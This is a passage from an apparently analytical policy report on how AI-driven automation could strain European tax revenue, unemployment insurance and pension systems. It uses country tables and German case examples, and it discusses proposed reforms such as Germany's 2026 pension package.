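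A complete freeze seems politically unlikely. Private consumption would grow by 17% while hospitals and schools offered the same services as before, and families who could afford it would presumably buy private care and tuition. The third premise is therefore largely a prediction about voters, and Bastani and colleagues do not forecast what governments will do. Governments could also relieve the budget by tying cash benefits to prices or wages, but automating public services as fast as the private sector would not prevent the rise.

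### Why Slovakia loses more than the Netherlands

When Bastani and colleagues applied the benchmark to 27 countries, the deficit rose in every country if services followed demand and fell in every country if services stayed frozen. The increase ranged from 0.41 points of value added in Luxembourg to 1.43 in Slovakia.

| | Tax rate on labour (%) | Tax rate on capital (%) | Gap (points) | Deficit if services follow demand | Deficit if services stay frozen |
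|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 38.3 | 9.2 | 29.1 | +1.43 | −0.98 |
| Greece | 43.3 | 15.6 | 27.7 | +1.38 | −1.77 |
| Italy | 44.2 | 19.9 | 24.3 | +1.20 | −1.28 |
| Sweden | 37.5 | 14.9 | 22.6 | +1.10 | −1.65 |
| Germany | 36.0 | 18.5 | 17.5 | +0.86 | −1.30 |
| Denmark | 36.0 | 21.8 | 14.2 | +0.74 | −1.74 |
| France | 39.0 | 27.4 | 11.6 | +0.59 | −1.93 |
| Netherlands | 30.2 | 23.1 | 7.1 | +0.42 | −2.53 |
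| Luxembourg | 34.5 | 27.2 | 7.3 | +0.41 | −2.02 |

The tax gap explains most of this range, and the size of the public sector matters surprisingly little. A high tax rate on labour does not put a country at risk if the country also taxes capital heavily, as France does. Ireland is the main exception, with a larger increase than its gap would suggest (1.20 points), partly because workers receive such a small share of its recorded market income. Multinational companies' profits distort that share.

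Germany's and Denmark's budgets are about equally exposed to automation, although Germany relies on contributions and Denmark on taxes. Both countries tax labour at an average rate of 36.0%. (For Germany, this is well below the 49.3% that the OECD calculates for a single worker on average pay, because it averages over all employees, including low earners and parents.) Denmark is slightly less exposed because it taxes capital more. Moving from contributions to income tax would therefore do little to protect a budget from automation if the income tax still fell mainly on wages.

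The ranking shows how much revenue each country would lose from the same amount of automation. Actual losses will also depend on how much each country automates. Far more firms use AI in Denmark than in Slovakia's part of Europe, so Denmark could lose revenue first even though its system is less sensitive to automation.

### When the owners live abroad

All these results assume that Europeans own the machines, which means the profits from automation stay in the country, where the state taxes them as capital income and again when the owners spend them. But foreign companies own many of the AI systems that Europeans use, so Bastani and colleagues also considered the opposite extreme, in which residents keep the capital they already have and foreign investors finance everything that automation adds.

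In the benchmark, foreigners then own about a fifth of the capital and receive roughly a tenth of all the income the country produces. If each country taxes capital income according to where the owner lives, the deficit rises by 2.9 points of value added, more than three times as much as before. Freezing public services no longer helps, since the deficit still rises by 2.9 points. Residents' incomes grow only through the small rise in wages, so they demand hardly any more services than they would get under a freeze.

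The deficit rises much less if the state taxes capital where firms use it, because foreign owners then pay the tax before they take their profits home. It rises by 0.8 points if services follow demand and by 0.2 if they stay frozen. Most of the remaining increase comes from consumption tax that the state cannot collect on money people spend abroad. These figures assume that foreign investors would accept a smaller return after tax without charging more for their capital.

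The figure of 2.9 is extreme because the calculation leaves out any income Europeans receive from assets abroad, such as shares in American AI companies, and assumes that pensions and other benefits grow with domestic output even though residents' incomes barely rise. The direction is still convincing. Taxing capital where firms use it is also difficult. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, describes how multinationals transfer software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries and record their profits there. If a German insurer replaced its claims staff with a subscription to an AI service, Germany would lose the tax on their wages, and the profit could appear in the accounts of a subsidiary abroad.

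### How wide is the tax gap?

Governments tax labour more heavily than capital in every EU country in Bastani and colleagues' data, but the size of the gap depends on some difficult measurement decisions. The most important is how to classify the income of self-employed people. A Greek shopkeeper's earnings are partly pay for her work and partly a return on her shop, but national statistics record them as a single sum, and the model counts all of it as capital income.

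This matters most in Greece, where such income comes to 22% of GDP and the recorded taxes on it to less than 1%. Counting it as capital income makes Greek capital look very lightly taxed. When Bastani and colleagues moved two thirds of it to labour, the Greek tax gap shrank by more than half and Greece dropped from second place in the ranking to 23rd. For the EU as a whole, the increase in the deficit fell only from 0.87 to 0.83 points. Sweden's rank depends on a similar choice. The country collects 9.1% of GDP in payroll taxes that the statistics do not class as part of employees' pay, and counting them as labour income reduces the Swedish increase from 1.10 to 0.91 points. The overall result is therefore fairly robust, but the ranks of individual countries are less reliable.

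About a quarter of the EU's revenue from capital comes from taxes on property, wealth and other holdings, which would not automatically rise with profits from AI. Excluding these taxes lowers the tax rate on capital income to about 14.6% and widens the gap with the rate on labour to 22.4 points. The same 4.5-point displacement then costs about 1.0 point of revenue instead of 0.79.

The gains from AI might also arrive in a form that governments tax more heavily than ordinary capital income. The 19.6% is an average over all capital income before depreciation, and tax law usually lets firms deduct the cost of worn-out equipment. If a few AI suppliers earned large profits because they had little competition, they would have less to deduct. Bastani and colleagues add such profits to their equation with a separate tax rate. Higher-taxed profits reduce the deficit, but governments would have to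 tax them as heavily as labour to cancel the loss completely. If the whole 4.5 points went into profits taxed at 30%, the tax-base loss would still be about 0.3 points. Companies also find these profits the easiest to move abroad.

### Has automation lowered Europe's labour share?

The evidence for the second premise is weaker in Europe than in the United States. In *The Decline of the Labor Share*, Bergholt, Furlanetto and Maffei-Faccioli (2022) compared four explanations for the fall in the American labour share and identified automation as the main one, though firms' growing ability to charge high prices was also important. Bergholt, Furlanetto and colleagues (2026) studied the large euro-area economies in *Understanding the Transatlantic divide in labor income shares*. They found that the European labour share was stable until the 1980s, fell for two decades and then stabilised, while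 the American share dropped sharply after 2000. They attribute the European pattern to changes in labour market institutions and labour supply. European firms installed many robots and computers after 2000, but the labour share remained stable.

*Automation and taxation* (Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis, 2024) compares tax revenue in 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016 with the number of industrial robots and the amount of computing equipment per hour worked. Before 2008, countries whose use of robots grew faster tended to collect less tax, with the clearest decline in taxes on capital. Income from both labour and capital also fell as robots spread. These associations largely disappeared after 2007. Computing equipment had a weak but more lasting negative association with total revenue. Hötte and colleagues conclude that fears for public budgets are short-sighted when they are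 based on a technology's early years, before new jobs have appeared elsewhere.

The warning is fair, but it offers limited comfort about AI. The study shows associations and cannot establish that robots caused any of the changes, and the 2008 financial crisis falls in the middle of the study period. The robots were also mostly in factories, while AI can take over tasks across the service industries that employ most Europeans.

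New tasks for workers are the most likely reason the labour share might hold up again, but the model has no mechanism that creates them. Its 5 points are a net figure: the market tasks that machines take over minus any new ones that workers gain. If the two were equal, revenue would grow with the economy. Revenue would also keep pace if AI made private-sector workers more productive without taking over their tasks. That would raise wages, and with them the cost of public services, but it wouldn't shift income towards capital. The size of the loss therefore depends on how much of AI's effect is automation and how much is augmentation, which nobody has measured reliably.

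### What full employment leaves out

The model assumes that everyone keeps working, so it leaves out the tax lost and the benefits paid when a worker loses her job. This makes its results too optimistic in this respect. In the first year of the pandemic, EU social protection spending rose by 3.6 points of GDP, about four times the benchmark effect. A wave of temporary displacement could therefore hurt budgets more in the short run than a gradual fall in the labour share, although budgets would recover as people found work.

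Wages might also fall. The model's modest pay rise depends on firms being able to rent all the extra capital they want, but 23% more machines and data centres would take time to build. When Bastani and colleagues recalculated the benchmark with no additional capital, displaced workers competed for the remaining tasks, wages fell by 9 to 10%, and the economy grew by only 0.6%. The deficit rose by 0.47 points if services followed demand. That is less than before, but the saving comes from paying teachers and nurses nearly a tenth less, which is not much of a success for a welfare state.

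In *Government size and automation*, Casas and Torres (2022) allowed working hours to fall, which brought their model closer to the case of a lasting loss of work. Firms in the model can produce with workers and ordinary machines or with "autonomous capital", robots and AI that need no workers. Casas and Torres set taxes at the OECD average and raised the weight of autonomous capital in production from zero to 45%, a figure taken from an estimate of the share of tasks that existing technology could automate.

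| Revenue as % of output | No autonomous capital | Maximum automation |
|---|---|---|
| Social contributions | about 15 | 2 |
| Tax on labour income | about 10 | 1 |
| Tax on consumption | 15 | 5 |
| Tax on capital income | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Total | 42 | 11 |

In Casas and Torres's model, revenue from labour taxes collapses, but revenue from capital taxes hardly rises, even though capital now earns most of the income. They assume that autonomous capital loses 20% of its value each year, compared with 6% for ordinary machines, so a large part of output goes into replacing it. That part yields no capital tax, because owners pay tax only on what is left after depreciation, and no consumption tax, because nobody consumes it.

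The 11% is the end point of a deliberately extreme exercise, so it and Bastani and colleagues' 0.87 points are not rival forecasts. At that point, output has grown so much that the state still collects more money than at the start. The earlier stages look worse because output stays flat or even dips until autonomous capital reaches a weight of about 30%, while hours of work and the state's share of output both fall. A country at that stage would have lost part of its wage base without yet becoming richer.

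## Insurance against losing a job

When software takes over somebody's job, the state stops collecting tax and contributions on her wage and usually starts paying her a benefit. Schaefer writes that the EU is betting that its existing welfare systems can cushion this kind of disruption. Most employees rely first on earnings-related unemployment insurance, which lasts for a limited time. Three other kinds of payment also help people who lose work, but under different rules.

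| Payment | Who gets it | Who pays | What sets the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | People without a job who have a contribution record | An insurance fund | Former pay |
| Social assistance | Households with little income and savings | Taxpayers | The household's needs |
| Severance pay | Dismissed workers, usually as a lump sum | The former employer | Law, contract or negotiation, often by length of service |
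| Short-time work benefit | Employees whose firm has cut their hours | In Germany, the unemployment insurance fund | Pay lost through the shorter hours |

Severance pay costs the employer the same whether the worker finds a job next week or never. Only insurance and social assistance keep paying while she is out of work, and insurance benefits do not depend on what her husband earns.

### What makes job loss insurable

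Insurance spreads a loss that few people suffer at any one time over many people who don't. For job loss this requires that spells out of work end, that many people pay in for each person who claims, and that the losses do not all arrive together. A fund balances its books when

> contribution rate = cost of a claimant as a share of the average wage × claimants ÷ contributors

Suppose a claimant costs the fund half an average wage, and benefits last as long as unemployment does.

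| Out of every 100 people in the labour force | Claimants at any one time | Contribution rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 lose their job each year and need six months to find another | 2.5 | 1.3% |
| 10 lose their job each year and need six months | 5 | 2.6% |
| 5 lose their job each year and need two years | 10 | 5.6% |
| 30 never work again | 30 | 21.4% |

German workers and employers together now pay 2.6% of wages into unemployment insurance. A fund can cover twice as many job losses at a bearable cost, but it quickly becomes expensive if people stay out of work for long.

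Temporary displacement mainly threatens the condition that losses are spread over time. If every call centre in a country adopts the same software in the same year, many workers claim benefits at once. A private insurer might go bankrupt, but a public fund can borrow from the government and repay the loan once its claimants are working and contributing again.

A falling labour share does not undermine any of the conditions for unemployment insurance. Contributions and benefits both follow wages, so when wages grow slowly, the fund's income and spending do too. Health insurance lacks this protection because its costs can grow faster than wages.

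A lasting loss of paid work breaks all three, yet the fund could stay solvent while no longer protecting the people it was built for, because benefits in practice have a time limit. If 3 of every 100 workers lose their job for good each year for ten years, and benefits stop after twelve months, no more than 3 in 100 ever claim at once. A year after the last job losses, 30 in 100 are out of work and none of them receives insurance benefits.

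Germany's unemployment insurance fund is short of money even without a wave of AI layoffs. In August 2026, news.de reported in *Höhere Beiträge drohen* that job losses in a weak economy had caused a shortfall and that contributions might have to rise.

### A clerk and a graduate in Germany

Suppose a 44-year-old office clerk loses her job after contributing for twenty years. She earned €2,400 a month before tax, has a child, and is in the tax class that the main earner in a married couple often chooses. *Merkblatt für Arbeitslose*, the German federal employment agency's guide to the 2025 rules, calculates the benefit for a case with these figures. The agency converts her wage to €80 a day and deducts a flat 20% for social contributions. She owes no income tax at this level, so €64 remains. As a parent she gets 67% of that, which is €42.88 a day or €1,286 a month. The agency also keeps her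 insured for health, long-term care and her pension.

Her benefit lasts twelve months. Two years of contributions would have earned her the same, because the agency looks back only five years and pays nobody under 50 for longer than a year. The limit rises in steps to 24 months for people aged 58 or over with four years of insured work. When her benefit ends, she can apply for means-tested support, but her husband's income may disqualify her.

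The rules partly protect her if she takes a lower-paid job. If she loses that job too, the agency will calculate her new benefit from her old, higher wage, provided that she last drew benefit within the previous two years. But she needs twelve more months of insured work to earn a new claim. If AI eliminates her second job after eight months, she can only draw what is left of her first claim, and only within four years of the date that claim began. The scheme therefore works better for someone who is displaced once than for someone who keeps moving into occupations that are about to shrink.

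A graduate who never gets a first job has no insured months, so he can't claim unemployment insurance. He goes straight to means-tested support, which the government planned to hold at €563 a month for a single adult in 2026, according to Baltic News' *Germany's jobless benefits set to remain frozen in 2026*. Someone who finishes an apprenticeship and isn't kept on would usually qualify for insurance, because apprentices pay contributions on their training wage.

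The graduate's case could become common if firms keep responding to AI by hiring fewer people, as Danish adopters did. A government could cover such graduates by changing the entry rule. Germany already treats some periods without a job as insured time, including a year of voluntary service and time spent raising a child under three, and it could do the same for the final year of a degree. Graduates would not have contributed towards these claims, and it would be better to fund them from taxes than from other employees' contributions, because all of society has an interest in graduates not starting out destitute.

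### Freelancers and shrinking jobs

Self-employed people in Germany can join unemployment insurance voluntarily, while employees in small "mini-jobs" are generally not covered, according to IamExpat's *Unemployment benefits in Germany (Arbeitslosengeld)*. People who expect to lose work are the most eager to join voluntary insurance, so the cost per member rises and lower-risk members leave. AI could make this worse, because a freelance illustrator, for example, can tell from her orders how likely she is to lose work.

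Compulsory membership would solve that problem, but it would still be difficult to decide when a freelancer has become unemployed. She has no employer to confirm a dismissal and no fixed wage for a benefit to replace. If a translator has no orders in March, she may have lost her market, taken a holiday or raised her prices.

The German definition of unemployment adds another obstacle, because anyone who works 15 hours a week or more counts as employed. A translator who spends 20 hours a week correcting machine translations for a third of her old rate therefore can't claim unemployment benefit, even if she has paid into the scheme for years. Nor can an employee whose hours fall from 38 to 18. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, expects AI to have roughly this effect, gradually removing tasks from jobs before eliminating the jobs themselves. It warns that social protection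 designed for stable, long-term employment is poorly suited to this gradual loss of work.

### Where €100 of lost earnings goes

People who lose their jobs can receive unemployment benefit, and they also pay less tax, which offsets more of the lost income. *How resilient are EU welfare systems to unemployment shocks?* (Bornukova and Riera Mallol, 2026), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, measures the combined effect of taxes and benefits. It simulates sudden rises in unemployment in all 27 EU countries using EUROMOD, a model that applies each country's tax and benefit rules to data on real households. On average, taxes and benefits absorb about 44% of the lost market income (income before tax and benefits). The share ranges from 17% in Bulgaria to 61% in Belgium.

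Lower taxes and contributions account for 70% of this effect and benefits for 30%. When households lose €100 of earnings, they pay the state about €31 less and receive about €13 more, so their disposable income falls by €56. But they never had the €31 to spend, so benefits replace only €13 of the roughly €69 they used to take home, or about a fifth. This share is far below the 60% in the German rules, presumably because many people who lose a job don't qualify for insurance or live in countries where it pays little.

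The 44% cushion holds for small and large shocks and across income groups, but its sources differ by income. For the richest fifth of households, most of it comes from lower income tax. The poorest fifth pay little income tax and rely mainly on unemployment benefits and social assistance. Bornukova and Riera Mallol consider countries with very weak benefits the most vulnerable.

They also compared the rules of 2014, 2019 and 2025. The total cushion hardly changed, but the share from unemployment benefits fell while the share from social assistance and housing benefits rose. Even top-ranked Belgium has been cutting back. Its government planned to tax unemployment benefits more heavily from 2026, and a trade union predicted that some recipients would fall below the subsistence level, according to The Brussels Times' *Unemployment benefits more heavily taxed from 2026*.

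### When the jobs come back, and when they don't

In a recession, the state can borrow the €44. This lets households spend more than they otherwise could, which protects other people's jobs. When the people who lost their jobs return to work, the state collects its €31 again and stops paying the €13.

Europeans tend to stay in the labour market through a downturn. Cyprus Mail's *EU jobs market absorbs downturns better than US study finds* (2026) describes a European Central Bank working paper on 15 EU countries between 2000 and 2020. After a fall in growth, the share of working-age people who had a job or were looking for one barely moved, whereas in the United States it fell for around four years. Young, less-educated and non-native workers fared much worse than average, and young people and recent arrivals are also likely to have short contribution records.

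If the jobs don't return, public budgets lose the €44 every year. Earnings are about half of the EU's value added, so a permanent loss of a tenth of all earnings would cost public budgets around 2% of value added a year, before counting any extra tax on the profits of automation. Budgets would recover part of that cost as insurance claims ran out, but only by leaving households poorer. The tax part of the cushion would continue indefinitely, but it helps little when someone has no income to tax.

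Pulkka and Simanainen (2021), in *Socio-Economic Performance of European Welfare States in Technology-Induced Employment Scenarios*, simulated such a lasting loss for the EU and Britain before today's AI existed. They took 2018 estimates of each occupation's chance of being automated and moved that share of its workers into unemployment. The shares ranged from 34% to 64% in one version and from 28% to 57% in a milder one. Each person who lost a job was assigned the income and benefits of a similar person who had been out of work for a full year. The simulation used the tax and benefit rules of 2018.

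| Average result | Higher estimates of automation | Lower estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from direct taxes and contributions | −38% | −32% |
| Social spending | +19% | +16% |
| Share of people in poverty | 37% | 33% |

Social spending rose by less than a fifth although a third or more of workers lost their jobs. In Romania and Croatia it hardly rose, while revenue collapsed. Only Finland, Luxembourg, Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and France kept poverty below 30% in both versions.

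These numbers are no longer a useful forecast. The 2018 estimates assumed that machines could not do tasks that need social or cognitive intelligence, so they placed the greatest risk in occupations that need little training. AI has since moved into professional work. The simulation also left out any rise in profits, which governments would tax, and any change in policy. It is still a good illustration of what existing rules do when unemployment lasts. Most of the damage to public budgets came from lost revenue, and much of the damage to households came from benefits that were too small. Eichhorst, an economist at the IZA research institute in Bonn, similarly found that minimum-income support becomes especially important where insurance has gaps or a crisis is severe and lasting.

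### Longer or higher benefits

The simplest fix is to make the insurance more generous. Watt and Watzka (2020) examined a proposal for EU-wide minimum standards, including a benefit of at least 75% of previous net pay. At that rate, the German clerk would get about €1,440 a month instead of €1,286. The graduate and the translator would gain nothing unless the entry rules also changed.

A longer benefit would help the clerk more than a higher one if she needed two years to train as a nursing assistant. The usual objection is that people who can draw benefits for longer take longer to find work, and that employers make worse offers to people who have been out of work for a long time. This is a reason to tie an extension to training, so that she gains a qualification during the extra months. The objection is weaker when vacancies are few, because searching harder then mostly changes who gets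 them.

German politics is moving the other way. The federal audit office wants to cut benefits for older recipients (Anhalt, *Arbeitslosengeld ab 50 soll gekürzt werden*, 2026). The IAB research institute estimated that shorter benefits could save billions of euros (IAB, *Kürzere Bezugsdauern beim Arbeitslosengeld*, 2026), but concluded that they would not solve the fund's financial problem (dpa-AFX, *IAB*, 2026). The Greens have proposed turning the scheme into an "employment insurance" that supports people throughout their working lives, including during the digital transition (Deutscher Bundestag, *Grüne fordern Arbeitsversicherung*, 2026). Shorter benefits for people over 50 would be poor preparation for AI, because older workers have the most to lose if their occupation disappears and the fewest years left to recover the cost of retraining.

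### Short-time work

Short-time work insures the job itself. Under the German scheme, Kurzarbeit, a firm in trouble cuts its employees' hours instead of dismissing them, and the employment agency replaces part of the net wages they lose, at the same rates as unemployment benefit. To qualify, the fall in work must be temporary, the firm must have tried other remedies, and normally at least a third of its staff must each lose 10% or more of their hours (Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues, 2025, *Short-Time Work Extensions*). Support lasts up to twelve months, but governments extend it in crises, and they raised the limit to 28 months during the pandemic. At the peak, about one employee in six was on the scheme, which cost around €22 billion in 2020.

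The expansion of Kurzarbeit, Germany's short-time work scheme, probably prevented a lot of unemployment at first. Aiyar and Dao (2021), in *The effectiveness of job-retention schemes*, compared German states that the pandemic had hit to different degrees. They estimated that without the expansion, the unemployment rate would have been 3 percentage points higher at the worst point of the recession.

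Keeping firms on the scheme for longer seems to achieve much less. In December 2012 the German government unexpectedly doubled the limit on support from six months to twelve for firms that had joined after June, but not for those that had joined just before. Brinkmann and colleagues compared workers in the two groups and found no evidence that the extra months prevented unemployment. Firms with only six months of support kept their staff by holding down pay, so wages at firms with twelve months grew by up to 5.9 percentage points more over four years. More workers left when support ran out, but nearly all of the increase came from people moving straight to another employer. The extension had mostly subsidised wages and, if anything, kept workers from changing jobs.

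The two findings are compatible because a firm that suddenly loses all its customers can't save every job by negotiating lower pay, and no such shock occurred in 2012. German wages are also relatively flexible, so longer support might save more jobs in a country like Italy, where firms have less room to adjust pay.

The evidence on short-time work most relevant to AI comes from the 1990s, when reunification permanently destroyed much of East German industry. *Short-time Work and Unemployment*, a 2026 study from the Berlin research institute DIW, finds that short-time work did workers no significant harm in the 2008–09 crisis or the pandemic, but damaged their long-term prospects after reunification, though less than unemployment did. Long spells may be risky even in a temporary crisis. Vogtenhuber, Steiber and Muehlboeck (2024) found that earnings stayed lower after people left pandemic short-time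 work, especially if their spells had been long or repeated.

Kurzarbeit suits a factory waiting for orders better than an insurer whose software now handles its claims. The insurer would struggle to qualify because it couldn't plausibly call the loss of work temporary. A government that waived this condition would be paying people to stay in disappearing jobs. The scheme could still help if workers used the time to move to other jobs. In July 2026 the German government proposed letting employees in struggling industries try out a new job before giving up the old one, according to Tageblatt's *Beschäftigte sollen leichter neue Jobs erproben können* (2026).

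### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people whose new job pays less than their old one. Suppose the clerk finds work in a shop for €1,900 a month, €500 less than before. A scheme that covered half the gap for two years would pay her €250 a month. Unlike unemployment benefit, it rewards her for starting work sooner. She receives it only if she changes jobs, whereas short-time work supports people who stay with their employer.

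The best evidence comes from a programme in the United States for workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It covered up to half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years, but only for people aged 50 or over. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) measures the programme's effect by comparing people who lost their job just before and just after turning 50, using data on 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. Because the rules for disability benefits also change at 50, the study subtracts the difference between the same two age groups among workers whose firms had applied to the programme and been refused.

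In the first two years, eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job. The difference disappeared after four years, but by then they had earned over $18,000 more in total, not counting the subsidy, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned about $68,600 on average. The gain came almost entirely from returning to work sooner, and eligible workers did not take worse-paid jobs. The government recovered the cost of the subsidy because it paid less unemployment benefit and collected more tax.

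Wage insurance gets people back to work faster, but it did not move more of them out of declining industries, which supporters had hoped it would do. Most of the displaced workers changed industry, but eligible workers were no more likely to do so than the others. The insurance doesn't steer people towards jobs that will last, which matters if AI is about to affect their next occupation too.

Germany has tried wage insurance for workers aged 50 or over. The scheme covered 50% of the gap between their old and new wages in the first year and 30% in the second, but few people used it. Hyman and colleagues suspect that one reason was that workers had to apply before starting the new job. Letters about the scheme raised awareness much more than participation. A new version should probably pay automatically, since tax offices already know what people earned in both jobs.

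The American results may not hold for a large wave of displacement. The programme covered a small share of workers, who could find jobs sooner without noticeably reducing other people's chances. If half a million clerks received the subsidy at once, they would compete with each other and with unsubsidised workers for the same vacancies, and employers might offer lower wages because the state made up part of the difference. If the loss of work lasted, many people would have no new wage to top up, and those who found a job would still be badly paid when the two years ended. The graduate would get nothing, because he has no former wage to insure.

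## Pensions paid by today's workers

When a worker loses her job to software, the pension fund soon loses the contributions she was making to other people's pensions. Years later, she also draws a smaller pension herself.

In a pay-as-you-go system, each month's contributions have to cover that month's pensions:

> contribution rate × average wage × contributors = average pension × pensioners

Dividing both sides by total wages gives the rate the fund needs:

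> contribution rate = (average pension ÷ average wage) × (pensioners ÷ contributors)

Suppose the average pension is 37.2% of the average wage and there are two contributors for every pensioner. Contributions then have to equal 18.6% of wages, which is what German workers and employers together pay now. The actual German ratios differ, because federal taxes cover part of the cost. If a tenth of the contributors lose their jobs while wages and pensions stay the same, the contribution rate has to rise to about 20.7%. To keep it at 18.6%, the government would have to cut every pension by a tenth.

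If everyone keeps a job but pay falls by a tenth, total wages shrink by as much as before. But if pensions follow wages, they also fall by a tenth, and the fund still needs 18.6%. Linking pensions to wages therefore protects a fund against lower pay but not against fewer workers.

German law weakens this protection by forbidding cuts to the euro amount of pensions. Pensions can grow more slowly when wages do, but if wages fell by a tenth, pensions would stay the same and the contribution rate would rise to 20.7% after all. Bastani and colleagues calculate that wages would fall by almost that much in an economy that automates before building any extra machines.

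Temporary displacement does little harm to the German pension fund, because the employment agency pays pension contributions for people on unemployment insurance, based on 80% of their former pay. These contributions stop when the benefit runs out. If people stay out of work after that, the fund eventually recovers some of the lost money by paying them smaller pensions. Someone who worked for 20 years at average pay and then never again would get about €850 a month at today's values, compared with €1,913 after 45 years. Germany's Pensions Commission (Alterssicherungskommission, 2026) notes that even 45 years of full-time work at the minimum wage do not lift a pension above subsistence level without a supplement. A pension of €850 would leave many people dependent on means-tested support.

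### Prices, wages or output

Every pension system needs a rule for raising pensions from year to year. France links pensions already being paid to prices, which preserves what they can buy. Germany links them to wages, so that pensioners share in workers' pay rises. Links to output are rarer, but Italy uses GDP growth to increase the contributions recorded in workers' pension accounts before they retire.

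The choice matters most when wages and output grow at different speeds. The table starts from a contribution rate of 18.6% and assumes stable prices and a constant number of pensioners. The last row uses wage and output growth from Bastani and colleagues' benchmark scenario.

| What changes | Rate needed if pensions follow prices | If they follow wages | If they follow output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth fewer contributors; pay and output unchanged | 20.7% | 20.7% | 20.7% |
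| Pay a tenth lower; contributors and output unchanged | 20.7% | 18.6% | 20.7% |
| Pay 2.8% higher, output 12.6% higher | 18.1% | 18.6% | 20.4% |

When labour's share of national income falls, pensions linked to output become the hardest to fund from wages. Italy's pension system has this problem because what the state owes grows with GDP, while contributions grow with pay. A country that wants pensioners to share fully in the gains from automation would have to fund part of their pensions from taxes that also fall on profits.

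Indexation also affects the whole government budget. Cash benefits, mostly pensions, came to 17.6% of the EU's value added in 2023. In Bastani and colleagues' benchmark, these benefits grow as fast as the economy and the deficit rises by 0.87 points. Under a stricter rule that fixes benefits in real terms, spending on them falls by about 2.0 points of value added, so the deficit falls by roughly 1.1 points instead of rising. If benefits are tied to wages, which is also stricter than the benchmark, spending falls by 1.5 points and the deficit by roughly 0.7.

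The savings are this large because cash benefits equal 34 cents for every euro of labour income. If benefits follow wages and a euro of income moves from labour to capital, the state loses 17 cents of tax but spends 34 cents less on benefits. The savings from stricter indexation more than offset the rise in the deficit in all nine automation scenarios that Bastani and colleagues examined.

The budget improves because pensions grow more slowly than the economy. Output grows by 12.6%, while pensions rise by 2.8% if they are tied to wages and not at all if they are tied to prices. Relative to output, wage-linked pensions lose about 9% of their value and price-linked pensions about 11%. Workers' pay also rises by just 2.8%, so a wage-linked pension still replaces the same share of it, but both workers and pensioners fall behind the owners of capital.

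The actual savings would probably be smaller. Bastani and colleagues measure benefits before income tax, and a state that pays lower pensions collects less tax on them. They also assume full employment and leave out changes in the number of claimants.

### Germany's reform

Germany's pension contribution rate was 19.9% in 2007 and was expected to rise, but by 2018 it had fallen to 18.6%. The labour ministry's *Stabilität und Gerechtigkeit in der Rente auch in Zukunft* (BMAS, 2026) attributes the fall to rising employment among women and the arrival of workers from abroad. Unemployment also fell, from 11.7% in 2005 to 5% in 2019. Large job losses from AI would push the rate up while the country is ageing quickly. By 2040 Germany will have 45 people aged 67 or over for every 100 aged 20 to 66, up from 32 now. That raises the number of potential pensioners per worker by about 40%, whereas losing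 a tenth of all contributors would raise it by 11%.

The Alterssicherungskommission expects the contribution rate under current law to reach 20.2% in 2031 and 21.4% in 2050. Over the same period, the pension level would fall from 48% to 46.1%. The pension level is the pension of someone who worked for 45 years at average pay, as a share of the average wage, with both measured after social contributions but before tax. The employers' federation, BDA (2026), objects that these projections leave out a planned €4 billion cut in the federal subsidy and a planned cut in the pension contributions paid for people who care for relatives. Together, these cuts would add 0.3 percentage points to the contribution rate. In *Social Reforms in the AI Transformation*, a Centre for European Policy paper, Küsters and Kullas (2026) put the shortfall across all of German social insurance at over €50 billion in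 2027.

The Pensions Commission delivered 33 proposals on 23 June 2026, according to WSI (2026), a research institute close to the trade unions. The commission wants pensions to keep rising with wages and unanimously rejected tying them to prices for people already retired. Tying them to prices would save money while wages grow faster than prices, but people with long retirements and low incomes, especially women, would fall far behind. If prices rose faster than wages, the change would cost more than the present rule.

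If AI destroys jobs, the Commission's most important proposal is to change the "sustainability factor" in the pension formula, which slows pension increases when the number of pensioners grows faster than the number of contributors. The factor counts both groups in full-size equivalents, so two people on half the average wage count as one contributor. A parameter called alpha sets the pensioners' share of the burden. It was 0.25, which meant that pensioners bore about a quarter of the cost through smaller increases, while contributors and federal taxpayers paid the rest. The Commission would raise alpha to 0.33. If a tenth of contributors disappeared, the factor would then leave pensions about 3.7% lower than they would otherwise be, instead of 2.8%.

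The factor has no effect at present, because the government guarantees a pension level of 48% until 2031. If AI caused heavy job losses before then, contributors and taxpayers would bear almost the whole cost.

The Alterssicherungskommission would also tie the retirement age to life expectancy. For every extra year people live, they would work eight months longer and draw a pension for four months longer, which would probably raise the retirement age from 67 to 67.5 by 2041. If people actually retired six months later, the contribution rate would be 0.35 to 0.5 points lower. But a 66-year-old whose occupation has disappeared can't easily work longer and may spend those six months on unemployment benefit or means-tested support. The Commission sensibly asks parliament or an advisory council to check regularly whether the assumptions behind the higher age still hold.

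It rejected contributions on rents, dividends and other capital income. A pension replaces pay that stops at retirement, it argued, whereas capital income usually continues. Contributions on dividends would also create new pension rights, so the fund would gain money now and owe more later. If they created no rights, they would be a tax on members of the pension scheme alone. This is a good argument against collecting contributions on capital income, but it leaves open whether capital should help to pay for pensions. The federal government paid about €84 billion into the fund in 2023, and it could pay more from general taxes, including taxes on profits.

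When the report came out, Chancellor Friedrich Merz and labour minister Bärbel Bas promised to carry out the proposals unchanged (ntv, *Merz*, 2026). By September, Bas's party, the Social Democrats, was demanding a "fairness check" (Güler, *Umbau des Sozialstaats*, 2026). The Commission wanted to abolish early retirement without deductions for people with 45 years of insurance, but the bill that BMAS presented in November keeps it.

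However, from 2029 the bill would count only years of work, care or child-rearing towards the 45. A year on unemployment insurance, which usually counts today, would be excluded, so an employee displaced by AI at 50 could miss out on early retirement. The bill would help other people with irregular work by bringing self-employed people into the state pension and, from 2028, ending most mini-jobbers' right to opt out. The freelance translator would build up a pension, though her contributions would relieve the fund only until she retired.

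The cabinet was due to approve the bill in December 2026. The coalition has postponed the decision until 2027, against the chancellor's wishes, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Rentenpaket wird verschoben* (2026). None of these changes is law yet.

### A trigger for the labour share

Küsters and Kullas accept the Pensions Commission's projections for the next few years but criticise the reform for lacking a way to adjust if AI shifts income from wages to capital. They want the law to require regular checks on the labour share and the contribution base, and an automatic review when either crosses a set threshold.

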